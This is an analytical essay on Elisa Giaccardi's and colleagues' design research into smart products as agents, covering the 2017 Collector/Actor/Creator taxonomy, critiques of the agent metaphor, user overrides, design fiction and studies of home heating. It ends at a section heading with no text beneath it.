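# Elisa Giaccardi's work on smart products as agents and on delegating to them

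## The 2017 argument that smart products are agents with three roles

A smart product is an everyday object, such as a thermostat, a lamp or a baby bottle, that contains sensors, a small computer and usually a network connection. Engineers and manufacturers call the growing collection of these objects the Internet of Things. The idea goes back at least to 1991, when the computer scientist Mark Weiser imagined computers that would disappear into ordinary things and coordinate their work without much human attention. Designers of smart products have to decide how much a product should do on its own and what it should leave to the people who live with it.

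Elisa Giaccardi, an Italian design researcher, has worked on that problem for more than a decade. She came to it from metadesign, the design of tools and settings that let users keep designing for themselves, and became a full professor at Delft University of Technology in 2012, according to TU Delft's *Prof. dr. Giaccardi, E*. She has since moved to Milan. Politecnico di Milano's *Giaccardi Elisa* lists her as a full professor and leader of the Design Intelligences Institute.

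Giaccardi's best-known contribution to the debate about product agency, a product's capacity to act and affect people and other things, is a paper on which she was the third of four authors. Nazli Cila of the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences was the first author, Iskander Smit of the company Info.nl was the second, and Cila's colleague Ben Kröse was the fourth. They presented it in Denver in May 2017 at CHI, a large annual conference on human-computer interaction. Cila and Smit had introduced a workshop on the theme in Amsterdam in 2016 at the ThingsCon conference, which described the session as a chance to explore Cila's research.

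### Why the authors wanted a metaphor

In *Products as Agents*, Cila, Smit and colleagues (2017) complained that manufacturers put chips into objects to little purpose. They cited a blog that makes fun of the habit, as well as clothespins that send a message when the laundry is dry and socks that count their own washes. They thought smart products could be much more than this, but that designers lacked a way to discuss how connected products affect the people around them.

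The 2017 paper covers a wide range of products. Some report their status to a user and take orders, some learn from those exchanges, and some exchange information with other products and follow rules. The paper also includes products with no internet connection, as long as their internal workings adapt to a user's behaviour. Including these stretches the term "Internet of Things" and suggests that Giaccardi and her co-authors cared less about the network than about the capacity to sense and act without a command.

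The field already had many metaphors for smart products. One writer described the "information shadow" that trails a product's use, another wrote of enchanted objects, and a group of researchers called systems that react unpredictably to their users an "alien presence". Cila and colleagues found these metaphors vivid but of little help in comparing products. They wanted what the American scholar Donald Schön had called a generative metaphor. In *Generative metaphor* (1993, first published in 1979), Schön distinguishes metaphor as a way of looking at something from metaphor as a process that creates new perspectives, in which people carry a frame from one area of experience to another. He was writing about social policy, and UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making* quotes his view that the main difficulties there lie more in setting problems than in solving them.

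The same reasoning applies to a thermostat. A designer who sees it as a tool will try to make it easy to operate, while one who sees it as an agent will face other problems, such as what it will do when nobody is operating it and how a person can overrule it. A metaphor is generative only if it changes the problems people set, so the proposal is partly a prediction that designers who adopt it will set different problems.

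### The theories behind "agency"

Cila and colleagues drew the idea that a thing can be an agent from several bodies of theory that disagree with one another. Actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped found, treats people and things as equal actors in a network and holds that an actor becomes more real as it forms more alliances. Object-oriented ontology, a more recent philosophical position, also treats humans and objects as equals, but holds that an object is real regardless of its relations.

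Activity theory, which began in Soviet psychology, studies people and things through the activity that connects them. It holds that things can act, in the sense of producing effects, but that only living beings need to act. People therefore delegate to things, but never the reverse. Cila and colleagues also cite the feminist theorist Karen Barad, who sees agency as something that happens rather than something anyone has. In her account, a researcher makes an "agential cut", a temporary decision about what belongs to the thing under study.

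The authors take from these theories only the idea that humans and nonhumans can both act and affect each other, which they believe all the theories share.

That is a sensible shortcut for a design paper, but it does not quite keep them out of the dispute between activity theory and actor-network theory. They write that a user and a product that responds on its own continuously delegate action to each other, which actor-network theory allows and activity theory rules out. A reader who favors activity theory can lose very little by saying instead, for example, that a person leaves the heating to a thermostat, whose software now and then prompts the person to do something.

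### Collector, Actor and Creator

Cila and colleagues place the taxonomy's three roles on a scale of increasing agency, from the Collector through the Actor to the Creator. Two products with the same role can still differ in how much agency they show. Each role has its own recommended design approach.

A Collector senses, processes and reports data. The Lapka, a personal environment monitor, measures radiation, electromagnetic fields and humidity in a room and displays the readings as abstract shapes on a phone. A connected baby bottle by the designer Sander Bogers and his colleagues collected data that showed how the quality of a feed varied with noise, the temperature of the formula, the size of the teat and where the parent fed the baby. Parents who tested the bottle welcomed these less obvious patterns and changed how they fed their children. Cila and colleagues write that a Collector's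 agency ends once it has communicated the data, and that reflection and decision belong to the user.

For Collectors, they recommend combining sensor data with ethnography, the close study of people in their own surroundings. Sensors can record that something happened and how often, while an ethnographer can find out what it meant to the people present. Designers should then use both in the next version. More broadly, they argue that product teams mostly use such data to check and fine-tune a finished design, when they could use it to develop a new one.

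An Actor also senses and interprets, but it responds without waiting for a person. The designer sets a range of possible behaviour, and the product acts within that range based on how its software interprets what users do. Google's Nest thermostat, a familiar example, monitors activity in the home through the day and adjusts itself and the house to the pattern.

The stranger example is the Addicted Toaster, a speculative but working design that Simone Rebaudengo made with the London firm Haque Design+Research. In IxDA's *Addicted Products*, Rebaudengo describes sending five connected toasters to homes, offices and studios around London. Each had a motor that signalled the toaster's state by how fast and how often it moved the lever, and each compared its own use with that of the other toasters. The "addiction" was a software rule that, according to New Atlas, set the level of use that counted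 as satisfaction and raised it each time the host reached it. A toaster that was used less than this could post complaints on Twitter and try to contact people who had signed up on a website as possible new hosts. Cila and colleagues write that the toaster "relocates itself" if neglected, but people must have carried it, since the motor moved only the lever.

Some hosts talked to the toasters on Twitter, and some got annoyed and disconnected them. Offices held parties to get more toast made, or cheated by running several fake rounds in a row. Rebaudengo received frightened emails from people asking how to keep their toaster. These are a designer's anecdotes, without counts, and people who agree to host an experimental toaster are hardly typical. Still, they show that a crude rule in a simple machine can change people's behaviour in ways its designer might not expect, such as running the toaster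 just to raise its count.

Cila and colleagues recommend speculative design for Actors, which means making objects or scenarios that prompt discussion of possible futures. Their reason is roughly that nobody can tell from a specification how a product that acts on its own will change a household's habits. They add that designers should build things as well as imagine them. One of their examples is Marco Rozendaal, a Dutch design researcher who uses rough animated mock-ups to see how people interpret an object's movements and how those movements might affect what a user is doing.

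A Creator would change its own form, its surroundings or the way people use it. In 2017 this role was speculative, and the two main examples come from robotics laboratories. The first is the Starfish, a robot by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson that builds a predictive model of its own body by moving about and uses the model to develop new behaviours. Cila and colleagues describe this as "some sort of" self-awareness, which seems too strong, since the robot has only worked out the shape of its own limbs. The second example, by Eivind Samuelsen and Kyrre Glette, links a robot system to a 3D printer so that the system can print new robots or custom parts for the situation it meets.

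Because no Creator is in use yet for designers to observe, the authors recommend design fiction, a story about an invented product that designers use to discuss its consequences before it exists. They want these stories to cover the designer's job too. If a product can revise itself after the sale, its designer gives up some control over what it becomes and has to think about which choices to leave open.

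A single appliance can take on all three roles. A toaster that only logs its use and shows its owner that the household makes toast mostly on weekday mornings would be a Collector (an example added here for illustration). The Addicted Toaster, which looks for a new owner when its current one neglects it, is an Actor. Cila and colleagues suggest that in the near future a toaster might order custom 3D-printed parts for delivery to its owner's home to work more efficiently. That would make it a Creator, although someone would still have to pay for the parts and presumably fit them.

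The line between the roles is less clear than the toaster example suggests. Cila and colleagues class the Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker, as a Collector, although they mention that such trackers offer encouragement on a screen. They class Bambea as an Actor. It uses beacons on lampposts in an Amsterdam park and a phone app to send runners motivational messages. Encouragement on a wrist screen differs only slightly from encouragement on a phone.

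It is also unclear what the scale measures. The Nest learns from its users, while the Addicted Toaster follows a simple rule but causes far more trouble for its host. Which has more agency depends on whether learning counts for more than effect on people, and the authors do not settle that. Designers can use the three names as rough categories, but would have difficulty using them to rank products.

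### An argument from chosen examples

*Products as Agents* is a conceptual argument with no participants of its own. The parents with the baby bottle and the Londoners with the toasters took part in other people's projects. The paper does not sample products systematically but uses examples chosen to show each role clearly. Many are art projects, prototypes or research exercises, and very few are products that a shop would sell in quantity.

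No one tested the taxonomy either. A simple test would be to ask several designers to sort the same products into the three roles and see whether they agree; the Fitbit and the lampposts suggest that they might not. A harder test would compare teams that use the three roles in their design work to teams that don't. Only the harder test would bear on the claim that the metaphor is generative in Schön's sense. The paper also gives reasons for the methods it recommends for each role, but it doesn't test them by comparing, for example, design fiction with ethnography on the same Creator. Cila and colleagues were fairly modest about all this and said they intended the paper to start a discussion.

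### Van Dijk's objection

Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher at the University of Twente, thinks that describing smart objects as agents can be a fundamental mistake. In *Post-human interaction design, yes, but cautiously*, Van Dijk (2020) welcomes the move away from design that considers only humans, but criticizes some designers for treating smart objects as autonomous sense-makers, beings for which the world has meaning. He starts from enactivism, a view of mind on which living bodies make sense of their surroundings through what they do. Technologies can become part of that activity as extensions of a living body, but they cannot make sense of the world by themselves.

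Van Dijk makes the case with an imaginary household robot. Its camera feeds a neural network that outputs 1 when it detects a person and 2 when it detects a cat, and the robot acts on the result. People tend to say that the network learned the distinction by itself. Van Dijk argues that engineers chose the categories because they made sense to them, then used the network's ability to detect statistical regularities to apply them. Somebody also chose which qualities of the world the sensor samples, and at what resolution. Ironically, he adds, a machine that represents the outside world internally, reaches a judgement and then acts is built on the old picture of a detached mind steering a body, which post-human designers say they want to leave behind.

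Van Dijk argues that the practical danger of the metaphor is that it hides people. He thinks the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is better seen as an extension of the senses of data scientists at companies that want to observe consumers than as a sort of junior member of the household.

The argument about categories is convincing for a network that engineers train on labelled pictures. It is less convincing for the Starfish, because nobody gave that robot its model of its own body. Van Dijk could reply that people still built the robot and decided what it was for. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that every distinction in the machine is a human judgement. The Roomba argument does not depend on any theory of mind, because a company could still be collecting the data even if the vacuum cleaner were a sense-maker.

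He also criticizes only part of the field. He quotes Rozendaal, who wrote of intelligent products that cooperate autonomously in human activity, and Ron Wakkary, another design researcher, who described things as more like companions than tools. He calls Giaccardi's thing ethnography, which studies daily life through data from objects fitted with cameras or sensors, elegant and presents it as a good use of an agent metaphor. But Cila and colleagues cite Rozendaal with approval and write similarly about products that sense and act autonomously, so the objection applies to their paper too, whether or not he had it in mind.

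They partly answer this by calling agency a metaphor throughout and keeping from the theories only the claim that things act and have effects. A toaster that gets an office to hold a toast party has had an effect, whoever wrote its rules. Giaccardi (2020) later limited the claim more firmly for her own work in the chapter *Casting Things as Partners in Design*, where she sets aside whether things have intentions of their own and writes, "The question is methodological." She wants to know what designers can notice from a thing's position that they would miss from their own. One judges a method by what it reveals, and on that basis her position is close to van Dijk's.

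The reply is still incomplete, partly because the vocabulary keeps implying that things have minds. The 2017 paper attributes to Actors an "intention" to make a visible effect on everyday life. In *Technology and More-Than-Human Design*, Giaccardi and Redström (2020) explain that treating technology as a participant has nothing to do with giving it rights, and they argue that picturing it as a passive tool hides what learning systems do. Yet they also ask designers to account for the "worldview" of things and for what things "want to do". They define that worldview as the values, principles and logics that determine which actions a thing takes on which data. For a commercial product, those values would seem to come largely from the company that makes it, which is van Dijk's point.

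The Roomba is a harder case because Cila and colleagues define a Collector as a product that feeds data back to its user, other users or other products, but leave out the manufacturer. They do ask designers to respect privacy and informed consent. Giaccardi and Redström come closer to addressing the gap when they discuss Facebook, which appears to its members as a place to share news with friends and to others as a marketing platform or a tool for gathering data. They want designers to deal with all of those relations at once. That is good advice for a vacuum cleaner too, but it comes from considering who is behind the product and what they gain from it, and the terms Collector, Actor and Creator don't prompt designers to consider that.

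## Design examples and fiction about delegation, trust and accountability

In part of their 2017 paper, Cila and colleagues discuss what happens when people delegate control to smart products. Their account of Actors implies that products also delegate to people, which would make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### Who delegates to whom

In actor-network theory, a smoke alarm that chirps because its battery is low (an example added here) has delegated changing the battery to the tenant, much as the tenant has delegated detecting smoke to the alarm. In activity theory, only people can delegate, so the manufacturer has delegated the reminder to the alarm, but the alarm has not delegated anything to the tenant.

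Suppose the tenant ignores the chirp and a fire breaks out. An investigator using activity theory would look to the people involved: the manufacturer who thought a chirp was enough, the landlord who chose the alarm, and the tenant. The theory can't determine which of them is to blame. An account that also lists the alarm as a delegator may describe the events well, but a manufacturer could use it to play down its own part, even though delegating a task does not necessarily transfer responsibility for the result. This is close to van Dijk's worry that the agent metaphor hides people.

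Cila and colleagues want products to respond or delegate as the situation requires, and by "delegate" they seem to mean leaving the matter to the user. This is reasonable advice under either theory. Their examples of products that get this wrong are a film, a shoe and a set of blinds.

### A fork, a shoe and some blinds

*Uninvited Guests* (2015) is a film by the London design studio Superflux. Thomas, aged 70, has lived alone since his wife died, and his children send him devices that track his health from a distance. Vice described a fork that counts calories, a cane that counts steps and a bed that keeps messaging his phone to get him to sleep by ten. Thomas finds ways to make the devices falsely record that he is meeting his goals, which fools his children. The devices fail because they are intrusive, and they would be just as unwelcome if they measured everything perfectly.

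It was also Thomas's children, not Thomas, who delegated the job of watching him to the devices, and he has to live with the result. An off switch would not help him much, because his children would presumably notice that the data had stopped.

Cila and colleagues expect anyone whose routines are invaded by a smart product to cheat as Thomas does. That is plausible, but Thomas is a character in a comedy and his devices are props. Superflux calls the devices "diegetic prototypes" in *friends electric*, which is about a later project. The term means objects that exist as working technology only inside a story. Making the film did produce one small piece of evidence from real homes. Anab Jain, the studio's founder, told Vice that her team had asked Airbnb hosts for permission to place fake smart objects around their homes, and that she thought many of the hosts suspected covert surveillance.

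The talking shoe, a collaboration between Google and Adidas, turned readings from pressure sensors and an accelerometer into spoken encouragement or teasing. Cila and colleagues imagine it asking a motionless wearer whether they are a statue. Friends at home might laugh, but the same remark could embarrass someone waiting for a bus among strangers. The researchers doubt that the shoe could tell these situations apart.

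Even "misjudged" may give the shoe too much credit. According to the project's entry at Cannes Lions (2013), an advertising festival, agency copywriters wrote every line, and particular activities triggered them. An accelerometer probably gives much the same reading when the wearer stands still in a kitchen as at a bus stop. Only the copywriters judged what was funny, and they did so in advance, without knowing who would be listening. The entry also presents the shoe as a demonstration to give advertisers ideas, so Cila and colleagues' complaint that it will always be a gadget is a little unfair.

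The blinds example comes from Peter Bihr and Michelle Thorne's *Understanding the Connected Home* (2015), a book they began in a one-week sprint and described as still in beta. As Cila and colleagues retell it, a coffee machine would close the blinds so that the milk lasts longer, the plants need them open, and a Nest thermostat would close them to keep the room cool. The products conflict even though each may be working exactly as its designer intended. Cila and colleagues note that users settle such conflicts for now, but expect designers to face new problems once products negotiate more among themselves.

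### Designers' responsibility and the user's override

The paper's answer combines the views of two design researchers. Daniel Fallman places the ethical responsibility on designers rather than users. Marco Rozendaal wants designers to leave users some freedom. A product may act on its own, in his view, but its user should always be able to temper or override what it does. Cila and colleagues call it naive to expect a product to foresee every situation, so a responsible designer has to let the user correct it.

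This works fairly well for the shoe. The wearer hears the remark, knows who is standing nearby and can silence the speaker, which Designboom's *adidas + google talking shoes by art, copy & code* described as optional. The wearer may still silence it only after an unwanted remark. The shoe could also post its comments to Google+ and web advertisements, where the wearer was less likely to notice them.

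An override helps only a user who notices the action and can judge it. Someone who comes home to a dark room may not know which device closed the blinds, or what will happen to the plants or the milk if the blinds are reopened. Nazli Cila later returned to this example, without Giaccardi, in *Dramatic Things* (Cila, Lupetti and colleagues, 2025). She and her colleagues hired four professional actors, who spent about eight hours playing smart products and their user in six short situations. In one scene, the user was out and couldn't override anything while a thermostat and a flowerpot kept reversing each other's commands to the curtains, until the curtains broke.

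In another scene, a coffee machine would not make a third cup because the user had set a limit of two. It was snowing in April, and the actor playing the user eventually shouted at the machine. She said afterwards that having no chance to negotiate bothered her more than going without coffee. An override would have given her the coffee, but it would also have cancelled her own earlier decision. Rozendaal's rule favors what the user wants now. That seems right for coffee on a cold day, but less obviously so if the user set the limit on medical advice.

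The 2025 team also noticed that people who keep overriding a product lose the benefit they bought it for. The team adds that adjustable settings and overrides tend to depend on users knowing what needs changing and taking the time to change it. The study used actors instead of residents, and a flowerpot that can argue creates a livelier conflict than a real flowerpot would. The researchers acknowledge this artificiality and say they were looking for possible issues, not measuring users' experience.

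An adequate interface for the blinds would therefore need more than a button, and would at least have to show the user which product had acted and why. One of the actors suggested that the security camera could explain that it was opening the curtains so that the house wouldn't look deserted. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, argue more generally that autonomous systems inherently require joint control, which classical user interfaces don't handle well.

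Placing responsibility on designers also leaves a gap. When products from three companies send the blinds conflicting commands, there is no single designer to hold responsible, and the designers at each company may have had little say over its commercial choices. Fallman's point, as Cila and colleagues use it, is mainly about what designers should consider beforehand, but accountability also includes who must explain a failure afterwards, to whom, and with what consequences.

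Cila and colleagues do not use the words "trust" or "accountability" in their 2017 paper, and they do not develop a theory of either. But a product that its user can overrule may well be easier to trust, and a designer who accepts responsibility has made a start towards accountability.

### Amsterdam in 2040

Both words do appear in *Near Future Cities of Things* (2018), a design fiction by Maria Luce Lupetti of TU Delft and two of the 2017 authors, Smit and Cila. They moved the discussion from homes to streets, where most people who meet a machine have not chosen it. They thank Giaccardi for supervising the research, but she is not an author. They use the term co-performance, from Giaccardi and Lenneke Kuijer, for the idea that people and computational artefacts carry out everyday practices side by side.

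The team started from themes in Amsterdam's smart-city projects, such as security, mobility and health. They collected forecasts, news, existing products and robotics research, and used these to invent five machines. The cleaning robots, for example, draw on research into robot swarms and air purification. The team described and sketched the machines but did not build them.

They then wrote two conversations between Agathe, an eighteen-year-old from a Mediterranean island who has come to Amsterdam to train as a teacher, and her mother. Agathe is delighted with the city in the first conversation but has doubts a few weeks later, in the second. The authors wanted to avoid taking sides and kept the city familiar because readers may lose interest in a future that is too strange.

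They matched each invention with one dilemma, although they think all five dilemmas apply to all the inventions.

| Invention | What it does | What goes wrong | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escort drone | Follows people who seem at risk when they walk alone at night | A girl hides from it under her jacket | Responsibility |
| Cleaning robots | Collect litter and remove pollution, working in groups | A group stops cleaning and a bystander can't tell why | Delegation |
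| Delivery robot | Brings food, makes jokes and asks how customers feel | It comments on Agathe's change of pizza and asks if she is sick | Relationship |
| Rerouting bus | Changes its route with traffic and passengers' destinations | Passengers never know how long a trip will take | Priority |
| Shape-changing wearable | Becomes a mask, helmet, headphones or sleeping bubble | It inflates around a young man's face while he talks to a girl he likes | Adaptation |

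The drones assess the street, the time of day and the light. If they find a girl, an old person or a child walking alone, one of them follows overhead with a camera, a microphone and a speaker. When it detects danger, the police receive an emergency call and the drone makes a loud noise to alert people nearby. Agathe likes this at first. Later she sees the girl with the jacket and remarks that the drones always follow girls but only sometimes follow boys.

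Lupetti and colleagues use the drones to move the debate about responsibility away from robots that escape human control. They expect more practical questions about who owns such a system, who manages it and how it works. The drone over the girl with the jacket is probably doing what somebody specified. She might complain to the city, the operator, the engineers who chose the signs of risk or the police who receive the calls, and each could blame another. The story leaves open who should answer her. She also can't override the drone, since she isn't its user in any ordinary sense.

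The authors ask whether a machine can identify people who need protection without relying on discriminatory traits, and protect them without storing personal data. Part of the difficulty comes from letting the system choose whom to follow. If people could request a drone, as Agathe can request a bus to pick her up at home, the city would not need to guess from their sex or age who was vulnerable. An escort on request would still have a camera and would do less for someone who saw no danger coming, but the girl with the jacket could walk home without a drone.

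In the example about delegation, a student Agathe knows watches a group of cleaning robots for about ten minutes. They beep and move slightly now and then, but they are not cleaning. He can't work out what they are doing and can only be a bystander. Lupetti and colleagues explain that the more people delegate, the more autonomy the machines need, and that more autonomy means less human control, which can lead to unexpected behaviour. They conclude that designers should treat transparency and accountability as requirements.

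That conclusion is sound but incomplete, because transparency and accountability would call for different remedies here. The robots might be charging, exchanging data, waiting for an instruction or broken. A light or a short message could provide transparency by showing the student which. If they were broken, accountability would also require someone he could report it to, with the authority and some obligation to act. The paper names accountability as a requirement and lists questions about how machines can communicate their decisions and let people adjust an interaction, but it doesn't describe who would answer a complaint or work out what would make the machines' use accountable.

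Under "relationship", the authors ask how things can gain human trust and which design features enable it. A delivery robot might gain trust by telling jokes while the company behind it keeps a record of everyone's pizza orders. Agathe's unease suggests that a better question is whether the robot and its operator deserve her trust.

Two of the other inventions also challenge the idea that users should always be able to override a product. When Agathe's mother asks whether she could choose a faster bus when she is in a hurry, Agathe replies that everybody would then choose the fast one. The system deliberately runs some buses slowly at rush hour to keep traffic moving, and this benefit might disappear if every passenger could overrule it. Researchers use the term "price of anarchy" for the efficiency lost when people each choose what suits them. Lupetti and colleagues describe the opposite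 case, in which passengers give up their own convenience for the system. A city could still let people vote on the routing rules, or reserve fast buses for emergencies, without letting each passenger override the system.

Mark, the young man with the wearable, does have an override. Agathe thinks the device inferred from the noise around him and his raised heartbeat that he needed to relax. He notices at once, knows it is wrong and pushes it back to "inactive", but it inflates again several times until he leaves. He meets both conditions for a useful override, noticing and judging, but the override fails because the device doesn't treat his correction as final.

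### What invented cases can establish

The five dilemmas in the story were already familiar from the research literature. Lupetti and colleagues say the story made these abstract dilemmas concrete and turned attention from the machines to people's relationships with them. They also found writing it an easy way to discuss their own conflicting visions of the future. These are benefits to the people who wrote the story, and the paper reports no reactions from other readers.

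Examples and fiction can show that a conflict is possible and how it might arise, as Mark's case does with only a heartbeat, a noisy park and a plausible rule. They can't show how often such conflicts happen, because the writers choose both the machine and what goes wrong with it. They also can't show what people would accept. Agathe reports that other passengers don't seem to care much about the unpredictable buses, but Lupetti and colleagues wrote that line, and real commuters might care a great deal.

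To estimate how common conflicts are, researchers need to ask people who live with the products. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) reports interviews about how connected devices affected relationships at home, followed by a survey of 508 people in shared households. The study looked for benefits as well as conflicts, while a story about dilemmas has little reason to include benefits.

*Making a Room for the IoT* describes the Living Room of the Future, a design fiction built as an installation that audiences can enter, and reports preliminary findings on how acceptable people find connected devices in that setting. The installation gives visitors something physical to react to, but a short visit is a weak guide to what they would accept at home for years.

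## Studies of heating and home life

British households have lived with changing heating systems for about a century, which is a far longer test of delegation than a visit to an installation. Lenneke Kuijer, a design researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Giaccardi used that history to ask what devices should do in the home and who should decide. *Co-performance* (Kuijer and Giaccardi, 2018) does not cite *Products as Agents*, although it addresses much the same problem and appeared at the same conference a year later.

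### Performing a practice alongside people

Kuijer and Giaccardi start from theories of practice, a family of sociological theories about activities such as cooking, laundry and heating. A practice is a shared idea of how to do something properly. People keep the idea going each time they act on it, and they can also change it. Cooking in a microwave became an acceptable way to prepare a meal because people did it millions of times. Kuijer and Giaccardi count devices that sense and act while nobody is watching as performers of practices too. They disagree here with most of these theories, in which only people perform practices and a thermostat has the same status as a chair.

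They are inconsistent about whether computational artefacts are performers. Their introduction treats the artefacts as performers "in their own right", but a later passage denies them that status because they lack emotions and motives. The later passage fits the rest of the argument better. A thermostat's actions matter only because people want to be warm, and in the end only people can judge whether an action suits the situation.

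This is what Kuijer and Giaccardi mean by appropriateness. They want designers to focus on it "rather than autonomy and distribution of agency (or delegation)", because designers divide up the tasks before anyone has bought the product, while households keep changing their minds about what is suitable. The 2017 terms Collector and Actor describe how much a product does, whereas appropriateness is about whether it should have done it on a particular occasion. Kuijer and Giaccardi still have to discuss delegation, because each new heating system took over something that people used to do.

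### From coal fire to smart thermostat

For the history, they drew on Kuijer and Watson's earlier case study of social housing in the United Kingdom from the 1920s onward. For the present, they searched a large computing library in 2016 and 2017 and selected nine papers that describe a smart home thermostat in detail.

With a coal fire, people did nearly all the work themselves. They added fuel in batches when they judged the room needed it, and the fire went out if they left it alone. Nobody could sensibly keep a house warm this way overnight or while the family was out.

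Gas pipes and valves then took over the job of adding fuel. People still decided when to turn the heating on, but they also had to learn to turn it off, because gas keeps flowing whether or not anyone is in the room. Heating a sleeping or empty house became possible and, slowly, normal. British housing guidelines from 1961 still assumed that the heating would be off at night. By 2018 Kuijer and Giaccardi could point to an eco-label for thermostats that accepts homes never falling below 16°C. (They call it an EU directive, but their reference is to a page of the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

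The programmed thermostat replaced people's judgement about when to add fuel. It compares the room's temperature with a repeating schedule, and has no information about who is at home, what they are wearing or how they feel. A person who feels cold can put on a sweater, move about or close a door, but the thermostat can only burn more gas, even if the door is wide open. Heating shifted from warming people towards warming rooms, and people began to judge their comfort partly by the number on the thermostat.

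Smart thermostats also forecast the household's day. Between them, the nine designs use phone location, movement indoors, electricity use, the weather, sweat and skin temperature. Kuijer and Giaccardi found that smart thermostats are generally designed on the assumptions that daily life is predictable, that movement means a person is present, and that people always want to come home to a warm house. They argue that these expectations grew out of earlier heating technology, which would mean that designers are now working hard to meet a standard that older heating systems helped to create.

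The least certain part of this history is how heating an empty room became normal. Kuijer and Giaccardi think people probably left early gas fires on overnight or while they were out, by accident or as an experiment, and came to expect a warm room. They acknowledge that no systematic research tracked this and call their account "somewhat speculative". They also mention other influences, such as the push for natural gas, the spread of television and research on indoor comfort. The order of events fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that households became richer and bought more warmth, and a history of one country can't really separate the two.

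They also ask what would have happened if the designers of the first gas fires had kept the habit of adding fuel in batches. A fire that stopped after an hour, for instance, would have left somebody in the room to decide whether to keep it going. The nearest present-day example they give is a thermostat that shares heating decisions with the people present, although it was designed for offices.

### Whose judgement the thermostat carries out

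Someone who leaves the heating to a thermostat is in effect leaving it to the thermostat's designers, who made the judgement months or years earlier, using assumptions about when people are at home and what they will be wearing. Kuijer and Giaccardi accept that this is often welcome, since few people want to work out how much gas will warm a room by one degree. Problems arise when someone is ill, gets stuck in traffic or has an unexpected party, and such things happen fairly often in most homes.

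Residents can then correct the device or put up with it. Someone who is too warm while cleaning may take off a layer and leave the thermostat alone. If enough people do that, the practice changes to suit what the device can do.

The clearest case is a link between the Nest thermostat and the Jawbone UP, a wristband that tracked sleep. When the wristband detected that its wearer had fallen asleep, the Nest lowered the bedroom to a supposedly ideal temperature, which Jawbone put between 18.3 and 22.2°C. Kuijer and Giaccardi trace that idea to national health advice and research on sleep. They also cite less prominent studies that dispute the advice, and they worry about the energy people will use if sleeping in a heated room becomes normal. So designers, influenced by public-health officials and sleep researchers, set the temperature range for a bedroom that none of them had seen.

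A sleeper could presumably change the setting, but according to a newspaper review that Kuijer and Giaccardi cite, the system did not allow a sleep temperature below 15.5°C. Even a working override changes the temperature for only one night, and it gives the sleeper no way to dispute the designers' idea of a good night's sleep. Kuijer and Giaccardi call this a growing power imbalance, because a small number of experts shape what counts as proper in a very large number of homes, and their views carry the authority of science.

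The argument is persuasive about where the judgement comes from, but less so about whether the result is bad. The case relies on what the companies and a reviewer wrote about the products, and includes no reports from people who slept with the system on. Health advice may also serve a frail person better than habit does. If a person makes the final judgement, it still matters who, particularly when two people share the bedroom.

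### Eleven Dutch households

*The everyday enactment of interfaces* (Van Beek, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2023) examines how residents deal with a heating system that gets things wrong, which a history of heating can't show. In March and April 2022, Evert van Beek, a doctoral researcher at Delft, visited 11 households in the Netherlands that had heat pumps and some form of smart technology. Residents showed him around on video, acted out their routines and answered questions for about an hour and a half. He and his co-authors then looked for "crises", moments when a routine broke down and people did not know how to go on.

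Some conflicts arose because a generally sensible rule was wrong for the occasion. Fans in the bedroom of a couple the researchers call Gemma and Gideon sometimes started up loudly at night to correct the temperature. The couple's boiler heated a new batch of water only once every 24 hours by default. This was too little for their family of six, and their youngest child once had a cold shower.

Other residents did not share the system's criteria for success. Louise's display showed the air as "good" while she sat in a draught. She was also annoyed that she couldn't turn the heating down to save energy when she went out. The researchers note that this might save very little in such a well-insulated house. Louise is surely the best judge of the draught, but she may be wrong about the energy saving, which is a question of physics. Van Beek and colleagues treat both as conflicts over appropriateness,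 which blurs a useful distinction.

The sensors could also respond to the wrong thing. One couple woke up when a neighbour's cat set off the hallway lights.

Residents dealt with all this in practical ways:

- They did the job by hand. One man opened windows or switched on an extra heater when the automatic system failed to keep him comfortable.
- They changed the room. Gideon put up an indoor blind because the automatic sunshade kept opening and closing on summer evenings while the children were trying to sleep.
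- They changed the settings. A teenager found a web page meant for engineers and used it to quiet the ventilation, although the system later went back to normal.

Some of these fixes became permanent. One family's storeroom light would not come on if there was a little daylight, so they installed a shade that they pull down to darken the sensor. Van Beek and colleagues call such an arrangement an "enacted interface", a way of working with the system that residents create through use. They conclude that designers should stop trying to remove every conflict and leave residents more room to adjust things.

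The study covered real people using real equipment, so it is much better evidence that such conflicts happen than a story about Amsterdam in 2040. It can't show how often they happen, because the researchers looked for crises, relied on what one or two adults in each home remembered, and acknowledge that they may have missed the times when everything ran smoothly. Nine of the 11 households were renting and had little power to replace anything. Six of them lived in new social housing with the same equipment, and most of the examples above come from those six, so one installation may have caused some of the trouble.

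One of the design suggestions also fits poorly with Kuijer and Giaccardi's worry about power. Residents like to open windows while the heating is on, which can waste energy. Van Beek and colleagues therefore suggest that designers could use their influence to encourage saving, for example with a thermostat that slowly lowers its setting so that people have to act to stay warm. They want residents to be able to object, but a tenant who is ill or forgetful might get cold, and the designer would again have decided in advance what was good for the tenant.

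### Scooters, makers and their sensors

Van Beek and colleagues suggest that sensors could fill some gaps in residents' memories. Giaccardi had already used sensors and cameras in thing ethnography. In an early pilot, she and her colleagues fitted them to a kettle, a cup and a fridge. They noticed that people use the time spent waiting for the kettle to make a phone call or do some push-ups.

In *Interview with things*, Chang, Giaccardi and colleagues (2017) used the method on six scooters in Taipei for three days. A camera on the handlebars photographed the rider every ten seconds, and a phone recorded the route. Six professional actors then studied the material and answered a designer's questions as if they were the scooters. One finding was that couples and families value riding two or three to a scooter, which its designers consider misuse, because it brings them close together. The actors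 may have contributed as much to such insights as the cameras did. Chang and colleagues say they wanted rich ideas more than reliable or representative results.

A project by Tal Amram, a student whom Giaccardi co-supervised, went less well. Seven hobby makers took part, and four of them used sensors at home to find out what might be worth making. A couple learned something useful, but most had trouble relating the graphs to daily life and proposed gadgets that did things automatically, such as curtains that open at sunrise. One maker decided that the steady temperature of a shoe cabinet meant people were in the room and could not think of another explanation. When the makers swapped data, somebody else suggested using the cabinet to farm reptiles for leather. In her 2020 chapter, Giaccardi says the project failed to give makers the unexpected insights it was meant to provide, although she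 thinks the swap helped. It probably did help them think of new ideas, but the reptile suggestion doesn't show that anyone understood the data better.

### Resourceful Ageing

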